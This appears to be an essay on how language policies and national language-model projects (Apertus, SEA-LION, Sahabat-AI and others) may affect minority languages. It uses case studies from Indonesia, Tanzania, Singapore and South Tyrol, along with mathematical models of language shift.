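Indonesian is a form of Malay, which traders had used across the islands for centuries. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper on language models in Southeast Asia, nationalists preferred Indonesian to Javanese because it was not a colonial language, did not favour the largest ethnic groups, and lacked the levels of speech that mark rank in Javanese. The state taught it in schools, and President Suharto's government promoted it heavily from the mid-1960s.

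According to the census, the share of people who could speak Indonesian rose from about 61% in 1980 to 83% in 1990. The share who mainly spoke it at home rose much more slowly, from about 12% in 1980 to 15% in 1990 and 20% in 2010. This gap between knowledge and use has delayed the shift away from Indonesia's smaller languages. A similar gap is a disappointment in the Basque Country, where the language being promoted is the smaller one.

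Schools and official promotion probably explain most of the increase in knowledge of Indonesian. Whether people spoke it at home depended more on who their neighbours were, as Pepinsky and colleagues found in the 2010 census. A resettlement programme provides stronger evidence. In the 1980s the government moved about two million people, many of them from Java and Bali, into hundreds of new villages. In *Unity in Diversity?* (2019), Samuel Bazzi, Arya Gaduh and colleagues found that families were more likely to speak Indonesian at home in villages with many small ethnic groups than in villages with a few large ones, where people held on more firmly to their own languages. The national language policy was the same in both, so it can't explain the difference. The Q-value explains it quite well, because a common language is most useful where no single group is large enough for its members to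 talk mainly to each other.

The policy still mattered because it made Indonesian the common language of mixed villages. The Carnegie Endowment paper cites an assessment that 440 of the country's more than 700 languages are endangered and 12 extinct, and attributes the danger largely to Indonesian. But speakers of many of the smallest languages shifted first to a regional language. On Ambon and nearby islands in eastern Indonesia, for example, villagers mostly gave up their languages for Ambonese Malay, which has no official standing.

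### Swahili: a policy that arrived late

Tanzania is the usual African example of a successful national language. In 1967, six years after independence, Julius Nyerere's government made Swahili the language of all primary schooling, while secondary schools kept English. Primary enrolment was nearly universal by about 1980. Linguists generally estimate that more than 90% of Tanzanians can now speak Swahili, but only about a tenth speak it as their first language. The census records which languages people can read and write but has no regular series on what they speak at home, so researchers cannot track the shift as closely as in Indonesia.

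Swahili was also spreading before 1967. Traders had carried it inland, and German and then British officials had used it to govern and teach. Nyerere's policy extended it to almost every child and excluded the other languages, well over a hundred of them, from school. Davies concludes that Swahili took over the role of an imperial language in Tanzania "by suppressing local languages", but he offers no figures. The low estimate of first-language Swahili speakers is evidence against his claim in the countryside, where most families seem to have added Swahili to the languages they already spoke.

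In cities where Swahili is the everyday language, however, people born there drop the old ethnic loyalties and the languages that went with them, Mufwene said in *Lost Tongues and the Politics of Language Endangerment*, an interview with the University of Chicago's Fathom project. He said they speak Swahili instead, sometimes alternating with French or English. Migration to towns would probably have caused some of this shift in Tanzania even without any school policy. In neighbouring Kenya, which gave English a much larger role, city people from different ethnic groups also use Swahili with each other.

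### Mandarin in Singapore: two shifts in forty years

Singapore's Speak Mandarin Campaign is the clearest case of a government changing what people speak at home. Most Chinese Singaporeans had grown up with Hokkien, Teochew, Cantonese or another southern Chinese language. The government calls these dialects, although speakers of one often can't understand another. In 1979 Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew began urging families to speak Mandarin instead, so that Chinese Singaporeans would share one language and children would not have to cope with a dialect on top of Mandarin and English. Over the next few years, broadcasters replaced nearly all dialect programmes with Mandarin ones.

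The census shows what Chinese residents aged five and over spoke most often at home:

| | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese dialects | 50% | 31% | 19% | 12% |
| Mandarin | 30% | 45% | 48% | 40% |
| English | 19% | 24% | 33% | 48% |

The change was even faster among children. The share of parents who named a dialect as their child's main home language when enrolling Chinese pupils in the first year of primary school fell from 64% in 1980 to 7% in 1989. Some parents may have given the answer they thought the school wanted. But the figures are compatible with the 50% in the 1990 census if adults kept speaking Hokkien to each other and switched to Mandarin with the children.

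Hokkien had not been declining nearly this fast before, so the campaign and the broadcasting rules very likely caused much of the fall. Housing policy also contributed, because the state was moving families from districts where one dialect predominated to new estates where neighbours spoke several. This made a common language more useful, as in the Indonesian villages.

The campaign can't explain the later rise of English. The government treated English as ethnically neutral and as giving access to the world economy, and parents had already begun to choose schools accordingly. The share of children starting school in the Chinese-medium system fell from almost half in 1959 to about a tenth in 1978. From 1987 all schools taught mainly in English. Within a generation of Mandarin replacing the dialects in many homes, English was replacing Mandarin. Phillipson presents Singapore as a case of both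 accumulation and dispossession, which seems right, though his figure of more than half the population using English at home is too high. The census figure was 32% in 2010 and 48% in 2020.

### Ladin: a small language that held on

Small languages sometimes survive beside much stronger ones for a long time. Ladin is a Romance language spoken in a few valleys of South Tyrol, a mainly German-speaking province in northern Italy. The number of people in the province who declared themselves Ladin rose from about 12,600 in the 1961 census to about 20,500 in 2011, or from 3.4% to 4.5% of the population. Nearly all also know Italian and German.

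Ladin speakers could talk to each other in Italian or German, so contact alone gives them no reason to keep Ladin. But they make up most of the population in their valleys, and tourism lets young people earn a living there. South Tyrol has had wide powers of self-government since 1972. Schools in the Ladin valleys split most teaching equally between Italian and German, and teach Ladin as a subject. Residents' declarations of their language group also determine each group's share of public jobs, so the declarations record group membership and may overstate how much Ladin people speak at home. Even so, the community has not shifted to Italian or German in fifty years, though both are strong languages with official backing. The Gaeltacht has official recognition too, but many young people there can't afford a house.

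### What 6,500 languages have in common

Case studies can't show whether these patterns are general. *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues, 2021) looked for general patterns in 6,511 spoken languages, 37% of which were at EGIDS level 6b or worse. The study tested 51 possible predictors of endangerment, from climate to education law, and accounted for how related and neighbouring languages tend to resemble each other. Its best model explained 34% of the variation in endangerment.

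Bromham and colleagues found that having few first-language speakers was the strongest predictor of language endangerment. Languages were also more endangered where many nearby languages were endangered, where roads were denser, and in countries where people spent more years at school. National income and life expectancy were not associated with endangerment, so schooling does not seem to be just a sign of wealth. The researchers also cite a remote Indigenous community in northern Australia where, in every generation, people with more years of schooling used fewer elements of the Indigenous language.

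Languages that bordered on many others were, on average, less endangered. This is compatible with the Indonesian evidence on mixed villages because the two studies measured different kinds of contact. People in one valley can learn the language of the next valley and still go home to a place where everyone speaks their own, while people in a resettlement village live next door to speakers of other languages. Bromham and colleagues suggest that roads matter because they connect remote places to towns, trade and central government.

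The study can't show that schooling caused the loss, because it measures associations at a single point in time and uses national averages for schooling, which can hide large differences between a capital and its borderlands. It also found that languages were no less endangered in countries with a policy of minority-language education. One likely reason is that such policies vary widely. The American Bilingual Education Act of 1968, for instance, used children's home languages mainly as a bridge to English, whereas Basque schools teach the whole curriculum in Basque.

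Bromham and colleagues expect that, without intervention, the rate of language loss will at least triple within 40 years and more than 1,500 languages will no longer be spoken by the end of the century.

### Chains of languages, and four villages in Tibet

What happened in Singapore is an example of what the linguistic anthropologist Anna Luisa Daigneault calls "chain endangerment". As she describes it in Eesti Elu's *Language Sovereignty in an Age of Technological Colonialism*, regional languages replace local ones, larger regional languages replace those, and colonial languages finally replace the larger regional languages. A language in the middle of the chain therefore threatens smaller languages while being threatened by larger ones. Estonian officials want the big AI developers to train on the national collection of Estonian texts because they fear that technology will otherwise leave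 Estonian behind. But in the south of the country, standard Estonian is itself in a stronger position than smaller varieties such as Võro.

So far the chain is more a description than a tested theory. *The network nature of language endangerment hotspots* (Lee, Siew and Ng, 2022) mapped 3,423 languages at risk and found that critically endangered ones tend to have similarly endangered neighbours. Chains could produce such clusters, but so could a single government that neglects every small language in a region.

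In *Four villages in Tibet have a lot to tell us about AI*, Gerald Roche argues that AI will make hardly any difference to threatened languages because states neglect them. He spent years on the north-eastern Tibetan Plateau in China, where around 8,000 Tibetans in four villages speak Manegacha, a language distinct from Tibetan. The state funds no schools, books, broadcasts, street signs or medical translation in Manegacha, so Roche doubts it will fund the expensive work of building AI for the language. Manegacha speakers also face discrimination, both as Tibetans in China and as a linguistic minority among Tibetans, and software won't make anyone respect them. They have no political means of demanding better because China tightly restricts civil society.

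Roche is most convincing about politics. If people are denied respect and public services for speaking a language, a chatbot that works in that language does not change that. His economic argument has weakened because a small team can now add a language to an existing model cheaply and without a government's help, as the Welsh work on Jupiter-N showed. But that team had thousands of professionally translated texts, and a language not used in schools or books has almost none. Google added Tibetan to its translation service in 2024. That may help Tibetan against Mandarin, but it also gives Manegacha speakers one more thing they can do in Tibetan and not in their own language.

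Four villages under an authoritarian state can't represent every minority, though. Basque and Ladin speakers have elected governments with their own budgets and schools, and those governments can choose to fund and use a language model.

### Would a national model do the same?

A state that builds a language model to defend its national language against English is strengthening a language that itself dominates smaller ones. The history of Indonesian, Swahili and Mandarin gives some reason to expect that this will weaken the smaller languages. As with those policies, public money goes to one standard variety, and the language that parents already consider useful becomes more useful. The same ministries also control the schools and public offices where the earlier policies had most of their effect.

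Language models also differ from these national language policies in other ways. A school has to choose a language for each lesson, so teaching in Swahili takes time away from Sukuma, the largest of Tanzania's other languages. A model can work in both, and adding Sukuma would take only some money and effort away from Swahili. Singapore took Hokkien off the air, whereas a new model removes nothing that speakers already have. Much of the shift in Indonesia came from living among people who spoke other languages, and a chatbot doesn't create that kind of contact. De Swaan's measure counts the people one can talk to, so it excludes chatbots.

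Even if Indonesia built no model, most Javanese speakers would probably use a foreign AI product in Indonesian or English rather than in Javanese. A national model may therefore protect Indonesian without leaving Javanese much worse off than it would otherwise be.

The risk to smaller languages is greatest where the state makes the model hard to avoid. If a Tanzanian ministry put a Swahili-only AI tutor in every rural classroom, it would extend the 1967 language policy to the times when teachers now explain things informally in the local language. An optional Swahili app would add very little to what the schools have already done.

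## How could a language model change which language people speak?

A language model affects language shift only if it changes which language people speak to each other, and eventually which language parents speak to their children. For that to happen, speakers have to try the model in the minority language and keep using it. They then have to speak the language more, or less, with other people, and some of them have to change which language they speak at home. Hopes and fears about language models both depend on steps like these, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

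### Availability and use

*From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (Chang, 2026) describes many of these links for Hakka, a Chinese language whose speakers in Taiwan have been shifting to Mandarin. The research note offers eight propositions for other researchers to test and contains no measurements.

Chang distinguishes between a tool offering a language and people using that language in the tool. If a developer lists Hakka as supported, that shows only that the model will produce some Hakka. The model may spell inconsistently or mix in Mandarin words, and a user may still have to switch languages to finish the task. Even a good Hakka service may attract few regular users, because jobs, schools and families also influence which language people choose. Chang therefore looks for evidence that people complete real tasks in Hakka and keep doing so after the novelty wears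 off.

People may use a language little even when it is available and the law supports it. A 2011 law gave people in Wales rights to use Welsh in everyday life, but the Welsh Language Commissioner's *Bilingual drafting* reports that English is still generally the main written language inside Welsh organisations.

### How a model could help a language last

A language model could most directly change which language people speak by making a minority language usable in new domains. A Hakka-speaking shopkeeper, for example, might ask a chatbot about a tax form in Hakka, when previously the only help was in Mandarin. Parents who see that the language is useful for money and paperwork may then think it worth passing on, but this last step is doubtful. In Lewis and Simons's account, languages lose domains before they lose speakers, but that doesn't mean a language that regains a domain will regain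 speakers. Irish and Māori both gained official uses and broadcasting without a clear recovery at home.

A model could also make it easier to write in a minority language. Many people speak one fluently but learned to write only in the dominant language, and a model could correct their spelling or turn a dictated note into a formal letter. This would help less in an office where people write in English because a colleague can't read Welsh. Using a model may also make the written language less varied.

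Learners could get hours of practice from a chatbot. Chang recommends separate studies of fluent speakers, people with a family connection to the language, and beginners, since a tool may help one group but not another. Even learners who improve may not use the language more. Secondary pupils in Basque-medium schools have had more years of Basque than primary pupils, but fewer of them always speak it at break time.

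A language model could raise a language's prestige even if few people used the model. A teenager who finds that phones work in Hakka may stop thinking of it as a language for old people. Usage figures would not show this effect, so researchers would have to survey attitudes before and after the model's launch, including those of people who never tried it.

Finally, cheaper public services in a minority language help only if people use them. IWA's *Don't get lost in translation*, an article about the Welsh Assembly, argues that interpreters are not enough unless Welsh speakers use their Welsh. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) warns of a further risk, that the languages of communities that rely heavily on translation could become poorer if institutions use machines to translate high-value texts.

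### How a model could speed up shift

Chang's second proposition, P2, is the clearest statement of how a weak tool could do harm. Chang proposes that when a tool performs worse in a minority language, people who can use that language and are willing to start in it will switch more often to a dominant one, even after researchers allow for how well people know each language, what the task requires and which language they preferred beforehand. Those conditions matter because multilingual people often switch languages for reasons of their own. Chang doesn't count that as harm, only the extra switching by people who would rather have continued in Hakka.

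P2 is plausible and fairly easy to test. Researchers could give the same speakers similar tasks with a good and a poor Hakka tool and count how often they switched to Mandarin with each. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) suggests that performance across languages may decide whether AI widens digital divides, but that is a broader claim than P2.

Chang also expects speakers to compare languages. If Mandarin or English gives more reliable answers for less effort, people may switch to it without caring any less about Hakka. A better national model could then lead more people to switch, even if the Hakka tool stayed as good as before.

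A person who switches languages to use a chatbot won't necessarily switch with their children. A mother can ask a chatbot about a tax form in Mandarin and still speak Hakka when she puts her daughter to bed. Television is the best precedent for a connection between the language people use with a technology and the one they speak at home. Chang cites national surveys from 2004, 2011 and 2016 in which Fu-chang Wang and Jia-ling Peng linked the loss of Hakka between generations to television, migration out of Hakka districts and marriage with non-Hakka speakers. These associations don't show how much of the loss television caused. Television also reached children directly, as a talking AI tutor would, but a parent's typed question would not.

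Proposition P4 adds a feedback loop. If people write less in the minority language and reuse more uniform synthetic text, later collections of text will cover less of the language's variety. Chang says that new human writing or changes in how people govern the collections could interrupt the loop.

Translation could weaken a minority language by removing the need to learn it. In 2007 the Welsh scholar Richard Glyn Roberts argued that simultaneous interpreting was eroding Welsh in the districts where it was strongest. *Translating not always a good thing* (Griffiths, 2009) describes a conference where Roberts was the interpreter for nine health professionals who spoke Welsh and nine who didn't. Nobody needed him, because the Welsh speakers were about as fluent in English as their colleagues. Roberts said that people in this position find speaking through an interpreter frustrating. Griffiths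 adds that authorities appoint managers who speak no Welsh and rely on translation to make up for it.

Interpreting can also have the opposite effect, because it lets someone speak Welsh without excluding anyone. When Microsoft added interpreting to its Teams meeting software, Workplace Insight's *Microsoft Teams now offers Welsh and English translations during meetings* quoted a supporter who hoped that more people would use Welsh in meetings than before the pandemic. Neither that hope nor Roberts's conference is a measurement, but they suggest that interpreting helps only if speakers find it less trouble than changing to English.

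Economists have measured part of the translation route for large languages. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became available as an app in 2010. VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025), which summarises the results, reports that translators' employment fell in places that adopted the app more, and that better machine translation reduced demand for all five foreign languages studied (Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German). Welsh differs from these languages because the law requires public bodies to provide services in it, and because families value it for more than jobs. But better pay is one reason parents choose Welsh-medium schools, and that reason would weaken if employers could buy software instead of hiring Welsh speakers.

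Lastly, a language model can reduce contact between speakers. If a young woman asks a chatbot how to cook family dishes instead of phoning her grandmother, the two might lose an hour of conversation in Hakka each week, even if the chatbot speaks Hakka perfectly.

The table separates the links that have some evidence from the other links each route needs. The evidence for several links comes from earlier policies, not from AI.

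| Route | Observed link | Link the route also needs |
|---|---|---|
| New domains | Irish and Māori gained official and media uses | New uses lead parents to pass the language on |
| Easier writing | Welsh organisations write mainly in English despite rights to use Welsh | Difficulty with writing is a main reason, and software removes it |
| Help for learners | Many Basque speakers find Spanish easier | Practice with software leads to more Basque with people |
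| Prestige | Singapore's promotion of Mandarin changed what families spoke | An AI tool raises a language's standing enough to matter |
| Cheaper public services | More people use mainly Basque with council staff than at home | Speakers also choose Basque when software replaces the staff |
| Better answers in the dominant language | Loss of Hakka was associated with television | Poor tools make willing speakers switch, and the habit spreads to the home |
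| Translation | Demand for foreign languages fell in US labour markets | Employers and families value minority languages less for the same reason |
| Less contact | Loss of Hakka was associated with leaving Hakka districts | Chatbots replace conversations between speakers |

### An equation for language shift

Even if a language model did affect which language people speak, the effect might be too small to change a language's future. Mathematical models can show how large it would have to be, given their assumptions. The best known of these models comes from *Modelling the dynamics of language death* (Abrams and Strogatz, 2003).

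They imagine two languages competing for speakers. The minority language has a share x of the population, and the dominant language has the rest, 1 − x. Status, s, is a number between 0 and 1 for the social and economic opportunities that the minority language offers relative to the other. At 0.5 the two are equal. The equation for how x changes over time is:

dx/dt = c(1 − x)x^a · s − cx(1 − x)^a · (1 − s)

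The first term is the rate at which people switch from the dominant language to the minority one, and the second is the rate at which they switch the other way. The constant c sets how fast people switch, and the exponent a sets how strongly a language's share of speakers affects its attractiveness. Abrams and Strogatz fitted the equation to data from 42 regions of Peru, Bolivia, Scotland, Wales, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine and found an average a of 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.25. At that average, a language that doubles its share becomes about two and a half times as attractive.

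The minority language holds steady when the two flows are equal:

s(1 − x)x^a = (1 − s)x(1 − x)^a

Dividing both sides by x(1 − x) gives s · x^(a−1) = (1 − s)(1 − x)^(a−1), which rearranges to:

((1 − x)/x)^(a−1) = s/(1 − s)

Solving for x gives the share at which the flows balance, written x∗:

x∗ = 1/(1 + (s/(1 − s))^(1/(a−1)))

This balance is unstable when a is greater than 1, so x∗ is the share a language needs to survive. If the minority language's share is slightly above x∗, it gains more speakers than it loses, which makes it more attractive still, until everyone speaks it. It shrinks until nobody speaks it if its share is slightly below x∗.

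### What a small rise in status would do

Suppose a minority language has a status s of 0.40 and a is 1.31. The exponent 1/(a − 1) is then about 3.23. The ratio s/(1 − s) is 0.667, which becomes 0.27 when raised to that power, so the threshold x∗ is 1/1.27, or about 79%. If a new language model raised the status to 0.45, the threshold would fall to about 66%.

That rise in status from 0.40 to 0.45 would make a language spoken by 70% of the population grow instead of die out. A language spoken by 20% would still die out, because it would need a status above about 0.61, meaning that it would have to offer clearly better opportunities than its rival. But the equation gives it an initial rate of loss about a quarter lower at 0.45 than at 0.40, so it would last longer.

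The rise of 0.05 is invented. No one has measured how far an AI tool moves s, or whether it moves s at all. Researchers usually estimate s by fitting a curve to decades of speaker numbers, so a change caused by a tool released this year would take a long time to show up. The thresholds are also very sensitive to a. As a varies within one standard deviation of 1.31, the share needed at a status of 0.40 ranges from about 67% to almost 100%.

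Because s is relative, it can also fall when the other language gains status. A government that builds a model for the national language alone could lower the relative status of the minority languages without taking anything away from them. If it built equally good models for all of them, s might not change.

Abrams and Strogatz thought that policy could change the outcome. They credit law, education and advertising with slowing the decline of French in Quebec. When they extended the equation so that status, s, responds to the state of the language, the two languages could coexist. This requires support to increase as the language weakens, which a single software release doesn't provide. Khanna and Li describe a loop with the opposite effect, in which falling use leads to worse models, and worse models reduce use further.

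### Where the equation goes wrong

The equation assumes that everyone speaks exactly one language, so it leaves out bilinguals. Abrams and Strogatz acknowledged that bilingual societies exist, but argued that the two language groups in them had mostly lived apart until recently. The equation also assumes that the population is evenly mixed, with no villages or neighbourhoods where most people speak the smaller language.

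Templin (2019), in *A language competition model for new minorities*, objects that people rarely move straight from one language to another. They become bilingual first, and the change to speaking only the dominant language normally takes more than one generation. Templin also calls the status parameter in most of these models abstract and vague. *Principles of parametric estimation in modeling* similarly argues that a parameter explains little unless researchers can say what it stands for. In Templin's model, parents weigh attachment to their language against their children's prospects, and schools affect the result separately. An AI tool could influence the prospects without changing the attachment, and a single number for status can't represent that.

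The equation also fits some histories badly. It implies that a dying language loses a growing proportion of its remaining speakers each year. *Learning thresholds lead to stable language coexistence* (Tamm, Heinsalu and colleagues, 2024) compared this prediction with census figures for Welsh from 1891 to 2021 and for Swedish in Finland from 1880 to 2020. Both declines slowed in recent decades. For Welsh, the equation fitted worse than a plain exponential curve, which assumes a language loses the same proportion of its speakers every year.

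The equation did fit Quechua in Peru, where the decline is accelerating. According to the fitted curve, the main change between about 1950 and 2020 was that people almost stopped switching from Spanish to Quechua. The yearly chance of doing so fell from about 1 in 120 to 1 in 870, while the chance of switching from Quechua to Spanish rose only from 1 in 29 to 1 in 21. If that is right, a tool that brought in new learners might address more of the problem than one that kept existing speakers from switching. But the rates come from fitting the equation to the ages of today's speakers, not from observing individual people switch.

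*Identity-Based Language Shift Modeling* (2025) reviews several models that include a separate bilingual group but still predict that only one language survives in the long run. In one exception, people move steadily from each single-language group into the bilingual one, which allows monolingual and bilingual speakers to coexist. *Bilingualism beyond a transitional state and its societal stability* (2023) mentions that a well-known, more complicated successor to the 2003 equation could not reproduce the decline of Texas German.

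### Bilinguals who hide their language

In the Basque Country, Ireland and Wales, schools keep producing bilinguals who seldom use the minority language. To explain this, Uriarte and Sperlich (2021), in *A behavioural model of minority language shift*, look at what happens when two strangers meet and neither knows whether the other is bilingual. They argue that low prestige can't explain the pattern, because these languages have official status and their speakers want them to thrive.

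Each bilingual has two strategies. One is to reveal, by starting in Basque and changing to Spanish if the other person doesn't understand. The other is to hide, by starting in Spanish and using Basque only if the other person does first. Revealing risks an awkward switch and hiding seems polite, but two bilinguals who hide will speak Spanish to each other.

Say that a share α of the town is bilingual and a share p of the bilinguals reveal. Speaking Basque instead of Spanish gives a bilingual an extra benefit g, and a forced switch costs c (a different c from the one in the earlier equation). Compared with hiding, revealing gains g only when the other person is a bilingual who hides, and it costs c whenever the other person speaks no Basque. People imitate whichever strategy works better until the two are equally good:

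α(1 − p)g = (1 − α)c, so p = 1 − (1 − α)c/(αg)

If 30% of a town is bilingual and a speaker loses 0.3 times as much from an awkward switch as they gain from a Basque conversation, then p is 0.3, meaning 30% of bilinguals reveal that they speak Basque. When two bilinguals meet at random, both hide it 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and so speak Spanish. If the loss from switching fell to 0.2 times the gain, 53% of bilinguals would reveal that they speak Basque, and the share of these meetings held in Spanish would fall to about 22%.

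Uriarte and Sperlich fitted a version of the model to Basque street use by municipality and to daily use of Irish and Welsh by local area. Its predictions came close to curves they fitted without any theory. They concede that other theories could produce similar results. The model also has three adjustable parameters for each survey.

The explanation is most convincing in places with few speakers. In Bilbao, the bilingual share of the population rose from about 10% in 1997 to 24% in 2011, but street use of Basque fell from 4.5% in 1997 to 2.5% in 2016. The explanation is weaker for Basque-speaking towns such as Bermeo, where street use fell from 60% to 34% between 2006 and 2016. Uriarte and Sperlich suggest that people there feel Basque is safe and become indifferent about which language they speak. They infer this from the model and don't report asking anyone in Bermeo.

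In this model, a chatbot that answers in Basque would do little, because strangers still wouldn't know whether they both spoke Basque. Software that showed who else spoke Basque would help more. Live translation might also help if it let a bilingual keep speaking Basque with someone who spoke only Spanish. But the Welsh speakers at Roberts's conference chose English even though interpreting was available, which is a reason to doubt that translation would help.

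### Learning thresholds and loyalties

Tamm and colleagues changed the 2003 equation in a different way, by assuming that people can learn a language only if they meet its speakers often enough. The minimum share of speakers in the population is the number of these meetings a learner needs divided by the learner's total number of meetings in the same period. Someone who needs 60 conversations a month with speakers and has 300 conversations in total can learn a language if at least 20% of the population speaks it. If the total falls to 200, the minimum rises to 30%.

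This quantifies the danger of less contact. If people talk to chatbots instead of each other, a minority language may fall below the threshold at which newcomers can learn it, while the dominant language stays far above its own. If conversations with a chatbot also count as practice, chatbots could have the opposite effect. Tamm and colleagues didn't consider chatbots, so their model can't be used to determine which is more likely.

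Their version allows two languages to coexist if enough people can learn each of them. The minority language's share then moves towards a level equal to its status. When fitted to the Welsh censuses, the curve levels off at about 13% of the population. For Swedish in Finland since 1950, it levels off at about 5%. The Welsh curve's average squared error is less than a third of the lowest error the original equation gives with *a* at 1 or above. In this version, raising the status of Welsh by 0.05 would lift its eventual share from 13% to 18%, provided that learners still met enough speakers.

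Status matters even less in the model of Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2023), in *Modeling language ideologies for the dynamics of languages in contact*. They give each person a fixed preference for one of two languages, which may not be the one the person speaks. In one example, 27% of people prefer the more prestigious language and 73% prefer the other. If the more prestigious language has a pull of 0.70 on the people who prefer it, and the other has a pull of 0.68 on its own supporters, the less prestigious language takes over completely. With pulls of 0.80 and 0.55, the less prestigious language dies out, even though most people prefer it. If the 0.55 is raised to 0.60, both languages survive.

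Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues worked this out with equations and simulations, and their pull is a different quantity from Abrams and Strogatz's status. Their result still suggests that a small improvement could matter most among people who already want to speak the language but give it up because using it is too inconvenient. These are much the same people as in Chang's P2. The model also predicts that coexistence becomes less likely when groups with opposite preferences mix more, so the same tool might do more in a Ladin valley than in a large city.

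## Which languages do national and regional projects include?

A language model can directly help only the languages its developers include. National projects nearly always start with the state's official language and add a few others, usually ones already used in schools or public offices. They leave out most of the country's other languages.

The table compares the main projects. It gives a budget only where there is a figure for the project or the programme that funds it. The shares are rough because governments and linguists count languages differently. India's "scheduled" languages are the 22 that its constitution lists for official recognition.

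| Project and sponsor | Stated aim | Languages | Share of the country's languages | Budget | Recent version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss public universities and supercomputing centre) | An open alternative to commercial models | 1,811 in pretraining; about 40% of the text is not English | All 4 national languages | | 1.5, July 2026 |
| SEA-LION (Singapore's National Research Foundation) | Models that understand Southeast Asia | English and 7 others in version 4.5 | Under 1% of the region's 1,200 | S$70m over two years, shared with a second model | 4.5, May 2026 |
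| Sahabat-AI (GoTo and Indosat, with ministry backing) | Digital sovereignty for Indonesia | Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese, Balinese, Batak | Under 1% of 700 | | App, February 2026 |
| Bhashini (India's IT ministry) | Online services in people's own languages | 22 scheduled languages and some others | At least 18% of 121 | | Continuous updates |
| BharatGen (Indian government, IIT Bombay) | A home-grown base model | 22 scheduled languages and English | About 18% of 121 | ₹2.35bn, then about ₹10bn | Param2, February 2026 |
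| Adi Vaani (India's tribal affairs ministry) | Translation for tribal communities | Santali, Bhili, Mundari, Gondi | 3% of 121 | | Trial version, September 2025 |
| Latam-GPT (Chile's national AI centre and partners) | AI that reflects Latin America | Spanish, Portuguese; Indigenous languages planned | 2 of several hundred | About US$550,000 | February 2026 |
| OpenEuroLLM (EU and about 20 institutions) | Open models for European firms and administrations | The EU's 24 official languages and some others | All official languages, few of some 60 regional and minority ones | €37.4m | In development since February 2025 |
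| Norwegian models (National Library, University of Oslo) | Models based on Norwegian language and culture | Norwegian in both written forms, Northern Sámi | Norwegian and 1 of 3 official Sámi languages | NOK 20m for the library in 2025 | NorMistral-11B, 2024 |
| ALIA (Spanish government) | Public AI in Spain's languages | 35 European languages | All official languages | Part of a €1bn plan | ALIA-40B, 2025 |
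| Aina, Latxa and Nós (regional institutions in Spain) | Keeping each language usable in new technology | Catalan, Basque and Galician respectively | One each | | Several models each |
| UK-LLM (University College London, Bangor University, Nvidia) | Public services in the UK's languages | English, Welsh; Cornish, Irish, Scots and Scottish Gaelic planned | 2 of 6 | | September 2025 |
| TAIDE (Taiwan's science council) | A trustworthy local alternative to Chinese models | Mainly Mandarin and English | 1 of about 20, not counting English | About US$7.4m | 12B model, 2025 |
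| N-ATLaS (Nigeria's digital ministry and the start-up Awarri) | AI that understands Nigerians | Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba, Nigerian English | Under 1% of more than 500 | | September 2025 |

Some of these projects are less national than they look. Sahabat-AI's sponsors are the ride-hailing company GoTo and the mobile carrier Indosat. *Indosat CEO Vikram Sinha is building an AI for Indonesia’s local languages* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Qatar's Ooredoo and Hong Kong's CK Hutchison together own 65.6% of Indosat, while the Indonesian state owns 9.6%. But the communications ministry launched the app jointly with Indosat. *Indonesia launches Sahabat-AI app to drive local AI* (Tarre, 2026) quotes the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, promising technology "without barriers of language or culture".

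Protecting a language is also only one of several aims. According to Gordon's *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* (2026), European governments worry mainly about where personal data go, many Asian and Middle Eastern governments hope to build an industry, and smaller economies fear that a foreign supplier could cut them off. A government can achieve these other aims with a model in its national language alone.

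### Trained, tested or offered

The language counts for Apertus (1,811) and Sahabat-AI (five) measure different things. The Apertus figure includes every language in its pretraining text. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fine-tuning examples covered 149 languages and the tests covered 94. Products can cover even fewer. TextMate, a Swiss writing assistant that offers the new version of Apertus, handles "12+ languages", according to Liip's *Apertus 1.5*.

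A model may be pretrained on text in a language and still be unable to answer a simple question in it. The non-English web text for Apertus came from FineWeb2, a collection of web pages that software sorted by language. For many of the smallest languages, FineWeb2 contains little besides Bible translations and Wikipedia articles.

Fine-tuning data are better evidence that developers meant people to use a language. Apertus has about 46,000 fine-tuning examples for Romansh, which has some 60,000 speakers in Switzerland. These examples include dictionary entries, translated sentences and exercises in telling the regional varieties apart. They make up only 1% of the 4.2 million fine-tuning examples, while a single dataset in eight languages makes up 30%. Still, Hernández-Cano and colleagues believe nobody had previously assembled so much Romansh material for training a language model.

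The number of languages in the current version, Apertus 1.5, is less clear. The developers made it by training the first version further and adding images and audio. Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* mentions only "a large variety of languages". LM Studio's *Apertus v1.5* reproduces the model's standing instructions, which refer to "hundreds of languages" and put English at 60% of the text.

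Official descriptions of SEA-LION also differ on which languages it covers. *National Multimodal LLM Programme*, a page from IMDA, the Singapore agency that runs the programme, says that SEA-LION performs well in more than 13 of the region's languages, including Javanese. But AI Singapore's *Qwen SEA LION v4.5 27B IT*, which documents a model released in May 2026, lists fine-tuning only in Burmese, Filipino, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. The list omits Javanese, as well as Khmer and Lao, which version 3 supported. The developers built this model on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Qwen may already handle some of the missing languages. Other SEA-LION models may also cover more languages, so a Javanese speaker would have to try each version to find out which ones work in Javanese.

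### Official status

A language's legal standing is the best single predictor of whether a project includes it. Nigeria has more than 500 languages, and its model covers Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, the three that the constitution allows in the National Assembly alongside English. OpenEuroLLM has to cover Irish and Maltese because they are official EU languages. Catalan has many more speakers than either, but its inclusion is not guaranteed because it is not one of the EU's 24 official languages.

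The training text for Spain's ALIA-40B covers 35 languages, including Occitan, which is official in Catalonia because a few thousand people speak it in one Pyrenean valley. It doesn't include Asturian, which has far more speakers in Spain but only limited legal protection. The amount of available text doesn't explain the difference well, since the Asturian Wikipedia is larger than the Occitan one. The supercomputing centre that built ALIA-40B has since built translation software that covers Asturian, so the omission was due to priorities rather than technical limits.

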